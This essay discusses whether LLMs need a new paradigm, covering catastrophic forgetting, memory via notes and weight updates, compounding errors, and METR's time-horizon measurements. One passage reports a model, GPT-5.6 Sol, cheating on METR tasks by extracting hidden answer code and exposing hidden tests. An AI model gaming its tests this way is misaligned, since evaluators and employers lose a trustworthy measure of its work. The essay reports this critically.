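In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that current methods will fail because LLMs are the wrong kind of system, and asks how long it would take to find the right kind. He thinks that AGI will almost certainly use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Critics such as LeCun usually say that the field went wrong later, when it turned to LLMs. So the missing breakthrough might be about as big as the transformer of 2017, or at worst as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

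Alexander estimates when the next advance as big as the transformer will come by using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the best guess is nine more years. But the range around that guess is wide, and he puts the chance of such an advance within three years at 25%. He gives the same chance of an advance as big as deep learning within five years.

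His numbers fit a simple formula. If the last breakthrough came *a* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is *t* / (*t* + *a*). When *a* is nine, the chance is 3/12, or 25%, within three years and 50% within nine. There is also a 25% chance that the wait will be longer than 27 years. The formula therefore counts against certainty that AGI is decades away, but it doesn't show that AGI is near.

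The rule has also done badly before. Alexander's list of landmarks has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. Someone who applied the rule in 1976 would have expected to wait nine years and would have waited 34. Alexander replies that the number of AI researchers is growing at an unprecedented rate and that AI itself will soon add to it, so he treats the rule's estimate as an upper bound. That is reasonable if more researchers mean more breakthroughs, but less convincing if most of them work on improving LLMs. Alexander himself says that the leading companies won't risk pursuing alternatives while scaling still works. His estimate also assumes that one breakthrough will be enough.

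Some people who want a new approach do not expect a long wait. Chollet's forecast is 2030, and Sutskever's range starts at five years.

Alexander adds that companies could scale up a new method faster than they scaled up the transformer. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer, and he says companies spent most of those years scaling up. They now have the computing power to train a large version of a new system quickly. If LLMs ever stall, he expects companies to try existing alternatives, lose a few months, and then continue from where they left off. He therefore thinks the best forecast extends the current trend.

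This is most plausible for a method that can learn from the data companies already hold, as Chollet's program synthesis might. LeCun's world models would at least have a large supply of video. Sutton's agents would find it hardest to catch up, because they are supposed to learn from the results of their own actions, and more chips would not make a customer reply or a business succeed any sooner.

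## Does lasting memory need a new way of learning?

Nathan Lambert, who expects scaling to be enough, would answer no, and Steven Byrnes, who thinks new ideas have to reach the weights, would answer yes. Getting one fact into the weights is not hard. If the firm with the forgetful sales assistant had access to the model's weights, it could train the model on the manager's correction on Monday night, and on Tuesday the assistant would probably put February in the right quarter. But the training might also make the assistant worse at other things.

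### Why new training damages old knowledge

Suppose the firm trains the assistant on a single sentence, "February falls in the fourth quarter." As in pretraining, the procedure changes the weights to make each word of the sentence more likely. But a network spreads each piece of knowledge over many weights and uses each weight for many purposes. The weights that change on Monday night may also help the model with other firms' calendars, or with fractions, and the procedure does nothing to protect those abilities. In pretraining, such changes do little lasting harm because the model soon trains on text about other subjects, which undoes the damage, but on Monday night it trains only on this sentence.

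A network with two weights can show the effect. It multiplies its first input by weight *a* and its second by weight *b*, then adds the results. Both weights start at 1. An old question has the inputs 1 and 1, and the network correctly outputs 2. A new question has the inputs 1 and 0, and the right answer is also 2, but the network outputs 1. Training on the new question raises *a* to 2 and leaves *b* unchanged, because its input was 0. The network now outputs 2 for the new question, which is correct, but 3 for the old one. It could have learned both, since *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 give the right answer to each question, and training on the two together would have found those values.

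This is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers first saw in toy networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* sorts the remedies into three groups. Replay mixes old material in with the new. Regularisation limits changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. Other methods add capacity for new skills. The best known of these is LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. A LoRA takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, so a company could store one for every customer, but Transformer reports that it can't handle large changes in skill. Replay works well, but Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, point out that the amount of material to replay keeps growing as a model gains experience.

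People forget too, but learning something new rarely makes them forget arithmetic. A common explanation is that the brain has two learning systems. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, and the neocortex changes slowly, more like an artificial network. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages in forming a long-term memory. The brain stabilises a new memory during or soon after the experience. Later, partly during sleep, it replays the memory, which strengthens it and helps move it to the cortex.

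Karpathy compared the later stage to sleep. He told Patel that an LLM has no phase in which it goes back over what happened, thinks it through, writes practice material about it and trains on the result. He suggested that this training might change only a small part of the network, perhaps a LoRA for each person. Patel asked whether the ability might emerge by itself if developers rewarded models for remembering things across many sessions. Karpathy doubted it, because a model always starts from the same place when its context window is empty.

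The comparison with the brain is useful, but it doesn't show whether the quick store has to be made of weights. A notes file also stores new information immediately without overwriting anything. If a harness supplies the notes, the system still lacks a way to slowly transfer their contents into the network.

### What the storage figures prove

Patel's figures for Llama 3 seem to show how much better a model absorbs text in its context window than text in training. He didn't give his working, but the model's published design reproduces his numbers:

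- The model has 70 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they hold 1.12 trillion bits. Dividing by 15 trillion training tokens gives about 0.07 bits per token.
- For each token in the context window, each of the model's 80 layers stores eight "keys" and eight "values", which later tokens use to look the token up. Each key or value consists of 128 numbers, so the total is 80 × 16 × 128 = 163,840 numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 320 kilobytes, or about 2.6 million bits.
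- Dividing 2.6 million by 0.07 gives roughly 35 million.

The calculation shows that the weights cannot contain the training text word for word. Training has to compress the text enormously, which is why Karpathy calls the result hazy. But the calculation doesn't show that a model learns 35 million times as much from a token in its context window as from one in its training text. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to record which one it read. The rest of the 2.6 million bits hold the results of computations on that token and the text before it, which the model could redo from the text and its weights.

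Bits per token is also a poor measure of learning. If Meta had trained the same model on half as much text, it would have had twice as many bits per token and would almost certainly have been worse. The average hides large differences between facts, because one that appears in thousands of documents leaves a much stronger trace than one that appears once. Some of the compression may be useful. Patel himself argued in Dwarkesh Podcast's essay on learning at work that compressing experience helps people generalise.

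Storing 320 kilobytes of working state per token makes long contexts more expensive to run. Llama 3's weights take up 140 gigabytes, and the working state for a context of about 430,000 tokens would take up another 140 gigabytes.

### Longer context windows

A standard transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones. If a text is twice as long, processing the next token at the end takes about twice as many comparisons, and processing the whole text takes about four times as many.

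Even so, the length of a job may not be the main obstacle. In response to the complaint that employees need six months to become productive, optimists quoted in Patel's essay propose fitting those six months into the context window. In Dwarkesh Podcast's essay on data, Patel estimates a person's lifetime reading and listening by assuming about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, six months of 40-hour weeks comes to roughly 2 million words. That is more than the million tokens that Claude Fable 5.2 accepts, but not far beyond the two million that an older Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, could take. An agent would need more room, because its window also fills up with files, its own reasoning and screenshots. With Llama 3's design, two million tokens would need about 650 gigabytes of working state for a single employee. Newer designs can handle long contexts more efficiently. Karpathy mentioned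 DeepSeek's V3.2, which uses sparse attention, where the model processes each new token using only some of the earlier ones.

A model also has to use what is in the window, and accuracy can fall as the window fills. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, hid items in long texts and asked models with 3 billion weights to find them. A standard transformer found a hidden number every time at 64,000 tokens and 86% of the time at 128,000. Its success rate for long random identifiers fell from 83% to 64% over the same range, but it was also 64% at 8,000 tokens, so length can't be the whole explanation. These were small research models, and the results are weak evidence of how much accuracy a flagship model of late 2026 loses at a million tokens.

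Amodei told Patel that accuracy may fall when a company trains a model on short contexts and then lets customers use longer ones. If this mismatch is the main cause, companies can reduce the problem by paying to train on longer contexts. Patel took the remark as a sign that practice on short tasks doesn't carry over to long ones, which would be a worse problem, though he admitted he might be reading too much into it.

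Finding a hidden number is also much easier than learning from experience. An assistant might find any one of the manager's 300 corrections and still not work out what she wants in a new kind of report, because that requires seeing what the corrections have in common. The commenter under Patel's essay who had worked on long contexts worried about this because later examples in a window seemed to add so little.

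### Saved notes and retrieval

Notes avoid most of the computation that a long context window requires, because the recorded experience stays outside the window until the model needs it. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2020. The software around the model searches a store of documents for passages related to the current request and adds the best matches to the context window. According to Transformer, ChatGPT and Gemini do this when they search the web.

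The search can miss a note when a new task doesn't look like the old one. Suppose the harness files the manager's correction under sales reports. On Wednesday she asks which employees have earned a bonus for their work since New Year, and the company pays bonuses only for the fourth quarter. Her request mentions neither a sales report nor February, so the search may not bring up the note, and the assistant may look in the wrong quarter's bonus list. An employee who had understood the calendar would not need to search for it. The harness could load this note every time, but loading ten thousand notes would fill up the window again.

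However, notes have practical advantages over weights. The manager can read, correct or delete a note. She can also keep her notes when the developer releases a new model, whereas a LoRA works only with the model the company trained it on. Notes are probably the better form of memory for a rule that someone can state in a sentence, even if researchers solve catastrophic forgetting.

Saved notes are less promising for knowledge that nobody can put into words, such as Patel's taste in podcast clips. An agent can save examples of clips he liked, but it must generalise from them again each time it reads them. In Patel's saxophone example, the students fail because they have only written notes and no practice. Whether an LLM has the same problem depends on how much it can do with a good description and a few hundred examples in its context window, once it has retrieved them.

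### Updating the weights during use

Researchers have tried several ways of letting a model's weights change after training. Their experiments were small and tested different parts of the problem.

Lin and colleagues at Meta tried to reduce forgetting by updating only a few carefully chosen weights. They replaced one layer in the middle of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots, of which each token uses only a few. To learn a new fact, the method finds the slots that the fact uses heavily but ordinary text uses rarely, and trains only the top 500.

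The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, using 64 paraphrases of each. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general knowledge questions, fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights, by 71% with LoRA, and by 11% with the new method, which taught the model at least as many of the new facts. When the researchers trained every slot that a fact used, instead of selecting among them, the model still forgot a great deal, presumably because some of those slots also helped with things like grammar.

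The LoRA result counts against the simplest version of Karpathy's suggestion. A company could restore the original model by removing a person's LoRA, but with the LoRA in place, that person would be using a model that had lost much of its general knowledge.

Later work supports the main finding but shows that sparse updates can also limit learning. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to models that had already finished pretraining and again found little forgetting, while ordinary training badly damaged their ability to solve maths problems. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, rebuilt the method on a model with half a billion weights and trained it for a medical exam. The exam score rose by 2.5 percentage points, and two measures of forgetting stayed within about a point of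 where they began. LoRA and ordinary training raised the exam score more but also caused more forgetting. The model trained with sparse updates therefore kept its old abilities partly by learning less, whereas in Meta's experiment sparse updates had seemed to prevent forgetting without any loss of learning.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT built something closer to Karpathy's picture of sleep. A model with 7 billion weights reads a passage, writes out several things that follow from it, and trains on what it has written. It then answers questions without seeing the passage. The researchers used reinforcement learning to make the model write more of the kind of material that led to good answers.

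Before this training, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised the score only to 33.5%. Adding the model's own material raised it to 39.7%, and two rounds of reinforcement learning brought it to 47.0%, slightly higher than with material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. This fits Karpathy's claim that people learn from a book by thinking about it, not just by reading the words. It also gives some reason to doubt his worry that a model's reflections are too alike to be useful, although two rounds are too few to show whether the reflections would become repetitive over months.

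Memory was still the weak point. When the researchers trained the model on 200 passages together, it answered 43.8% of the questions. When they trained it on one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones gradually got worse. The method also needs questions with known answers to determine which reflections are useful, and most jobs don't come with them. For plain facts like those in this test, a notes file would still work better than changing the model's weights, because the researchers chose passages that the model could already understand when they were in its context window.

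*Training while reading.* Tandon and colleagues treat a long text as training data. Their model has direct access to only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it slightly updates some of its weights to better predict the text it is reading. A separate part of each updated block stays fixed to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

In a small demonstration, switching on these updates in an ordinary model helped very little. The researchers therefore also changed the original training, having the model practise updating itself on many texts and adjusting its starting weights so that those updates would work well. With 128,000 tokens of context, the 3-billion-weight version predicted text slightly better than a standard transformer and ran 2.7 times as fast. But it found only 3% to 6% of the hidden items, compared with 64% to 99% for the standard transformer.

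That is a reasonable tradeoff if the aim is to learn from experience. The researchers compare it to a student's first lecture on machine learning, which may still help her years later when she can't recall a word of it. But office work also requires remembering details, so a system for it would probably combine this kind of learning with notes. It would also have to keep what it learned. In these experiments, the model started each new text from the same weights, so the updates lasted no longer than information in a context window does.

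Google researchers want a memory that works at several speeds. Their earlier Titans design added a small module that changes its own weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. This is a limited answer to Sutton's complaint that nothing in an LLM changes when its predictions fail. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz and colleagues replace the usual two memories, one very fast and one frozen, with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. One block might update every few tokens and another only rarely. If a fast block loses something, a slower one may still hold it and help restore it. They built a model called Hope on this idea, but they addressed only the early stage of memory and left out anything like sleep.

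According to IBM, Google reported that Hope did better than a standard transformer on language and common-sense tests. Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI models at IBM, said the results suggest that updating at several speeds can reduce forgetting, though they do not solve it. He also gave a commercial reason to keep weights fixed, saying that customers rely on the rule that "if it worked yesterday, it should work today." A model that learned from each user would behave differently for each one and be harder for its developer to test.

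Products that learn from use tend to deal with this by updating in batches and checking the result. Datawizz (2026), which sells software for running specialised models, announced a system that turns a company's records into training material. When a support worker edits a suggested reply, for instance, the edit becomes an example of what the company prefers. The company then trains an update and tests it against recent requests before releasing it. The announcement is the vendor's own description of its product and gives no results. The system improves one model for a whole company, so it is closer to Cursor's autocomplete than to an assistant that gets to know its manager.

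These experiments suggest that lasting memory may not require an entirely new way of learning, which gives some support to the view that today's methods will be enough. All of them use gradient descent, the ordinary method of adjusting weights to reduce errors, but change which weights it updates, how often, or on what material. However, the models were small, and the tests covered facts, exam questions, short puzzles and predicting text. None of them showed a model getting steadily better at a job.

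### Whether notes and context amount to learning a job

Notes and a long context window may be enough for jobs like programming, where the written record already contains most of what a newcomer needs. It is unclear how many other jobs depend on judgement that people acquire through practice and can't explain, and whether a model can acquire that judgement by rereading examples.

Picking out macrophages on slides, the job of the biologist Patel met at dinner, would make a good test case. Suppose three copies of the same model do this job for several months, and an expert corrects their mistakes every evening. The first copy gets only the written instructions from the first day. The second also keeps the corrections, in notes and in its context window. The third keeps them too and also trains on them every night, with older material mixed in to limit forgetting. A new technician does the same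 job alongside them. Each morning all four get slides they have never seen, and once a month the copies take a test of their general abilities.

If the copy with notes and a long window eventually matches the technician, the job doesn't require learning in the weights. If it stops improving while the copy trained nightly keeps getting better, Patel is right that experience has to get back into the weights. If both level off well below the technician, that would point to Sutskever's explanation, because each copy would have kept its experience but learned too little from it.

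The researchers should also give the technician's own notes to a second newcomer. If the newcomer does the job well on her first day, the notes contain most of what there is to learn, and a model that fails with them can't use them well. If she also needs months of practice, better notes alone are unlikely to be enough for the model.

Amodei and Lambert should expect the copy with notes and a long context window to keep up with the technician, if not with 2026 models, then with models from the next few years. Patel should expect it to improve quickly in the first week and then fall behind the technician.

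## How errors limit reliability and long tasks

A sales assistant with a perfect memory could still get February right in 99 reports and wrong in the hundredth. How much this matters depends on how serious the mistake is and how many consecutive steps must go right. Karpathy bases much of his intuition about reliability on self-driving cars, which he worked on at Tesla from 2017 to 2022.

He told Patel that Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986, and that an early Waymo car gave him a perfect ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, which made him think the product was very close. In 2025 he still did not consider self-driving finished, because there were few driverless cars, they were not yet economical, and he suspected that people in remote centres helped them more often than passengers realised.

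Karpathy calls the work between a good demonstration and a finished product a "march of nines". He says each added nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the last. In five years at Tesla, his team got through two or three nines.

He expects the same march wherever failure does serious harm, such as a software bug that leaks the Social Security numbers of millions of people. Patel added that speed makes the problem worse. By his figures, a human driver makes a mistake about every seven years, but a coding agent works so fast that it would do seven years' worth of work, and make a mistake, much sooner.

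Patel also gave reasons why agents might improve faster than self-driving cars did. Much of the work on cars went into basic perception and common sense, which LLMs already have to some degree, and running another copy of a model costs far less than building another car. Karpathy doubted that LLMs have these abilities to the extent Patel suggested, but agreed that software is far easier to change than anything physical. He also made an exception for casual programming, where mistakes do little harm. The same would apply to Patel's podcast clips, since he can reject a bad one.

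### How small errors add up

Long tasks need more reliability than short ones. Suppose a task has *n* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the agent's chance of finishing is *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
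| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

In a debate at New York University in March 2023, LeCun used this kind of arithmetic to argue that LLMs were "doomed". An LLM produces its answer one token at a time, and he treated each token as another chance to make an error from which the answer could not recover.

The coding agents of 2026 work, which they could not do if he were right about that. His argument assumes that an agent never corrects a mistake. Under that assumption, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens while building a program would almost never succeed, even if 99.99% of its tokens were right. In practice, coding agents fix many of their own bugs, so a wrong step need not ruin the task. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but repairs nine out of ten of those errors. Its chance of finishing 100 steps then rises from 37% to about 90%, the same as if it got only 0.1% of its steps wrong.

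An agent cannot undo every mistake, and a fix can introduce a new one, as with Sutskever's two alternating bugs. The agent also has to notice the mistake first. A program that crashes produces an error message, but a sales report that puts February in the wrong quarter looks just like a correct one. LeCun's arithmetic still applies to the errors that an agent misses or cannot undo.

The same formula can also support optimism. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearranged it to show that an agent can complete ln(*s*) / ln(*p*) steps at a chosen success rate *s*, where ln is the natural logarithm. An agent that gets 98% of its steps right has an even chance of completing a task of about 34 steps. At 99% the task can be 69 steps long, and at 99.9% it can be 693. An improvement from 98% to 99% looks small on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length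 of task the agent can finish. Progress on a benchmark of short questions can therefore slow while the length of feasible tasks grows as fast as before.

If each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work and lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long, steady work produces exponential growth in task length. Someone can therefore accept Karpathy's march of nines and still expect rapid progress on long tasks. Progress looks slow when the task stays the same and has to go right almost every time, as in driving.

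### When a model sees its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether the chance of a mistake stays the same from one step to the next. They gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model only had to repeat this simple step, without outside knowledge or planning.

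All but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, a version of the open model Qwen3 with 32 billion weights, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. A model that stayed 99% accurate at each step would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. The models became less accurate as the task went on, whereas people usually get better at a task with practice.

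Either the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it could have caused the decline. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns, adding errors to some versions and removing them all from others. With an error-free record, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat below its starting level, so length did some harm. But accuracy fell further with every increase in the number of added errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from pretraining, which teaches a model to continue a text in the way it began, so a model that reads many wrong totals is likely to produce another.

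Models with more than 200 billion weights handled the length of 100 turns almost perfectly, but planted errors still made them perform worse. Telling models to check their own answers did not completely solve the problem. Deleting earlier turns from the context window helped.

Models trained to reason before they answer mostly did not show this effect. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier answers in the record were wrong as when all were right. The researchers suggest this may be because reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the right result rather than for continuing a text plausibly, and because these models worked through each turn without referring back to their earlier answers.

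Reasoning also allowed models to do much more in a single turn. The researchers measured how many additions each model could complete in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, which answered without reasoning, completed at most six, while its reasoning counterpart R1 completed more than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

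Adding numbers is very different from office work, where an agent has many possible actions and several plans may be good. The researchers also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents. However, they describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long work. Their result is still relevant to the proposal that a long context window could replace learning on the job. A window that holds a year of the sales assistant's work also includes its mistakes. Reasoning models coped with wrong sums by starting fresh each time, but an assistant that is supposed to learn from its past reports can't ignore them.

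### How METR measures long tasks

The steps in a real job, unlike those in an addition task, are nearly impossible to count, so METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced a measure based on these times, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task, normally six times. METR fits a smooth curve to the results, which gives the agent's predicted chance of success on a task of any length:

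success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, meaning the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR gets the 80% horizon from the same curve.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also compares the people METR times to new hires, because they have never seen the project before. An employee who already knows the code might do a "two-hour" task much faster.

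In May 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why AI agents succeed less often at longer tasks in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* He suggested that an agent may have the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Its success rate would then decline exponentially with task length, like radioactivity over time, and its 50% horizon would be its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

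This is the same compounding formula with minutes in place of steps, so the other horizons can be predicted from the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of it, and each further nine of reliability should divide the length by ten. Horizons were doubling every seven months when Ord wrote, so he calculated that agents would take about two years to gain one more nine on tasks of the same length. Karpathy's team at Tesla also needed about two years per nine, though this may be a coincidence.

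Ord's formula worked fairly well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15 minutes. The formula worked badly for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. METR first estimated that model's 50% horizon at 289 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes.

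### Why Opus 4.5 missed the prediction

Some of the gap may be noise. The confidence interval around the 289 minutes ran from 110 to 1,268. If the true value was 110, Ord's formula would give an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from 27.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks could also produce the gap, as Ord had pointed out before Opus 4.5 existed. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on half of the tasks, which are easy for it, and one hour on the other half, which are hard. Its overall success rate falls to 50% at a task length of about 3 hours and 14 minutes. From that figure, the constant-rate formula would give an 80% horizon of just over an hour, but the real one is about 41 minutes. On tasks of that length, the agent completes 98% of the easy ones and 62% of the hard ones. No single constant failure rate fits the combined results, even though the rate is constant for each kind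 of task.

METR's tasks seem to be mixed in this way. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and got varying results on the rest. Its horizon of about two hours therefore did not mean that it had a 50% chance of success on each two-hour task.

The difference affects how much users gain from running an agent several times, assuming they can recognise a good result. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. But repeated attempts could have raised GPT-5's success rate to about two thirds at most, because it lacked some skill or knowledge needed for the tasks it always failed.

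An agent may instead become less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Gus Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data using a curve that allows for this. The curve has an extra parameter, *k*, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model, and below 1 if the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every AI model he tested. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for most of the best models, and about 0.37 for people.

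Ord gave up the constant hazard rate because of Hamilton's result. In February 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the rate probably falls during a task and that *k* is about 0.6 for most agents. For Opus 4.5, which has a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, a *k* of 0.6 predicts an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, but the actual figure is 27. That would require a *k* of about 0.48, between the usual value for agents and the value for people. Ord had therefore expected Opus 4.5 to have a more human value, but Hamilton's estimate for it was similar to those for other agents, and Ord said he was "pretty puzzled".

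The lower *k* for people could mean that they are better at recovering from mistakes. Hamilton's interpretation is that someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes seldom fails later. He also found that larger models failed less often overall but did not have a lower *k*, which would mean that scale reduces errors without giving models this human advantage. However, his estimates for the weaker models rest on little data. METR's human results also combine people of different abilities, and Ord had noted that such a mixture makes the failure rate appear to fall even if it is constant for each person. The agents' results have a similar problem, because combining easy and hard tasks produces much the same pattern as an agent becoming less likely to fail as it works.

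Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for the AI systems hardly increased with length. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a 5-minute task is about as hard for a model as a 25-minute one, a slight change in the model's success rate can also change its 80% horizon a lot. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls within this range, so it may be less informative than it looks.

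Estimates are much less certain at 99% reliability, which is only Karpathy's second nine. For Opus 4.5, a constant failure rate would put the 99% horizon at about four minutes. Extending METR's curve, which gives 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, would put it at about seven seconds. Both figures are extrapolations. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Ord wrote that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's does, although the two fit the data about equally well. He concluded that these horizons are "deeply uncertain", even though much useful work requires that level of reliability.

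### Growth to 2026 and the limits of the test

The growth in 50% horizons is much clearer than the details of any one curve. METR's January 2026 update estimated the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and, on the new set of tasks, about every three months since 2024. METR later corrected a statistical mistake in its estimates, but the overall trend did not change. According to Kwa and colleagues, models improved mainly because they became more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. LeCun's argument did not account for these improvements.

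In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the rest have estimated times. Once a model completes most of these long tasks, there are few failures to fit the curve to, so a handful of results can move the horizon by many hours.

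In METR's June 2026 evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. The model's 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, and more than 270 hours when it counted those attempts as successes. When METR excluded them, the horizon was 71 hours, with a range from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

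METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it thought GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The lowest figure seems the most relevant to an employer. If a program passes its tests because the agent found the answers, it may fail as soon as a customer uses it, and the problem may go unnoticed until then.

In its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR used five difficult tasks to judge how much the model might speed up AI research. One was a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

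The November update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. An agent could therefore work reliably for hours on tasks that a computer can check and still produce nothing useful when asked to design tests.

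### Reliability outside the benchmarks

METR says that its tasks are cleaner than real work. They come with complete instructions and clear rules for success, and the agent seldom has to deal with other people. Agents performed substantially worse when METR had people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but widely varying horizons.

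AI companies have begun to publish figures on how well agents do real work inside the company. The technology writer Ramez Naam used these figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do at work. OpenAI gives monthly figures for how often its agents succeeded on tasks of different lengths, while Google's figures cover a single period. By Naam's reading, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Judging by the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, he estimated that their 80% horizons on METR's tasks should have been roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

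Much of this gap may come from how METR measures time. Naam notes that an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR times, so a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might count as well over two hours on METR's scale. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours in METR's tests, which would be less than twice as long. His larger gap depends on an extrapolation to newer models. Opus 4.5's hard-to-interpret result was also measured at the 80% threshold.

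Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would imply, is harder to explain away. A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would delay useful agents by a fixed time, but a growing gap would mean that the benchmark trend also exaggerates the pace of progress. One possible explanation is that researchers give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, including harder tasks of the same length, which would hold down the success rate. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to test its old and new models on the same sample of real requests.

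Long simulations test whether an agent can keep a job going after its first mistake. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine business by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each decision was easy, but each run required a great many. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and the models rarely recovered. These failures did not coincide with the context window filling up, so lack of space was probably not the main cause. Because the experiment used models from early 2025 or before, it is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. But it describes a failure that an average success rate can hide, in which an agent does well for weeks and then acts on one false belief until the business collapses.

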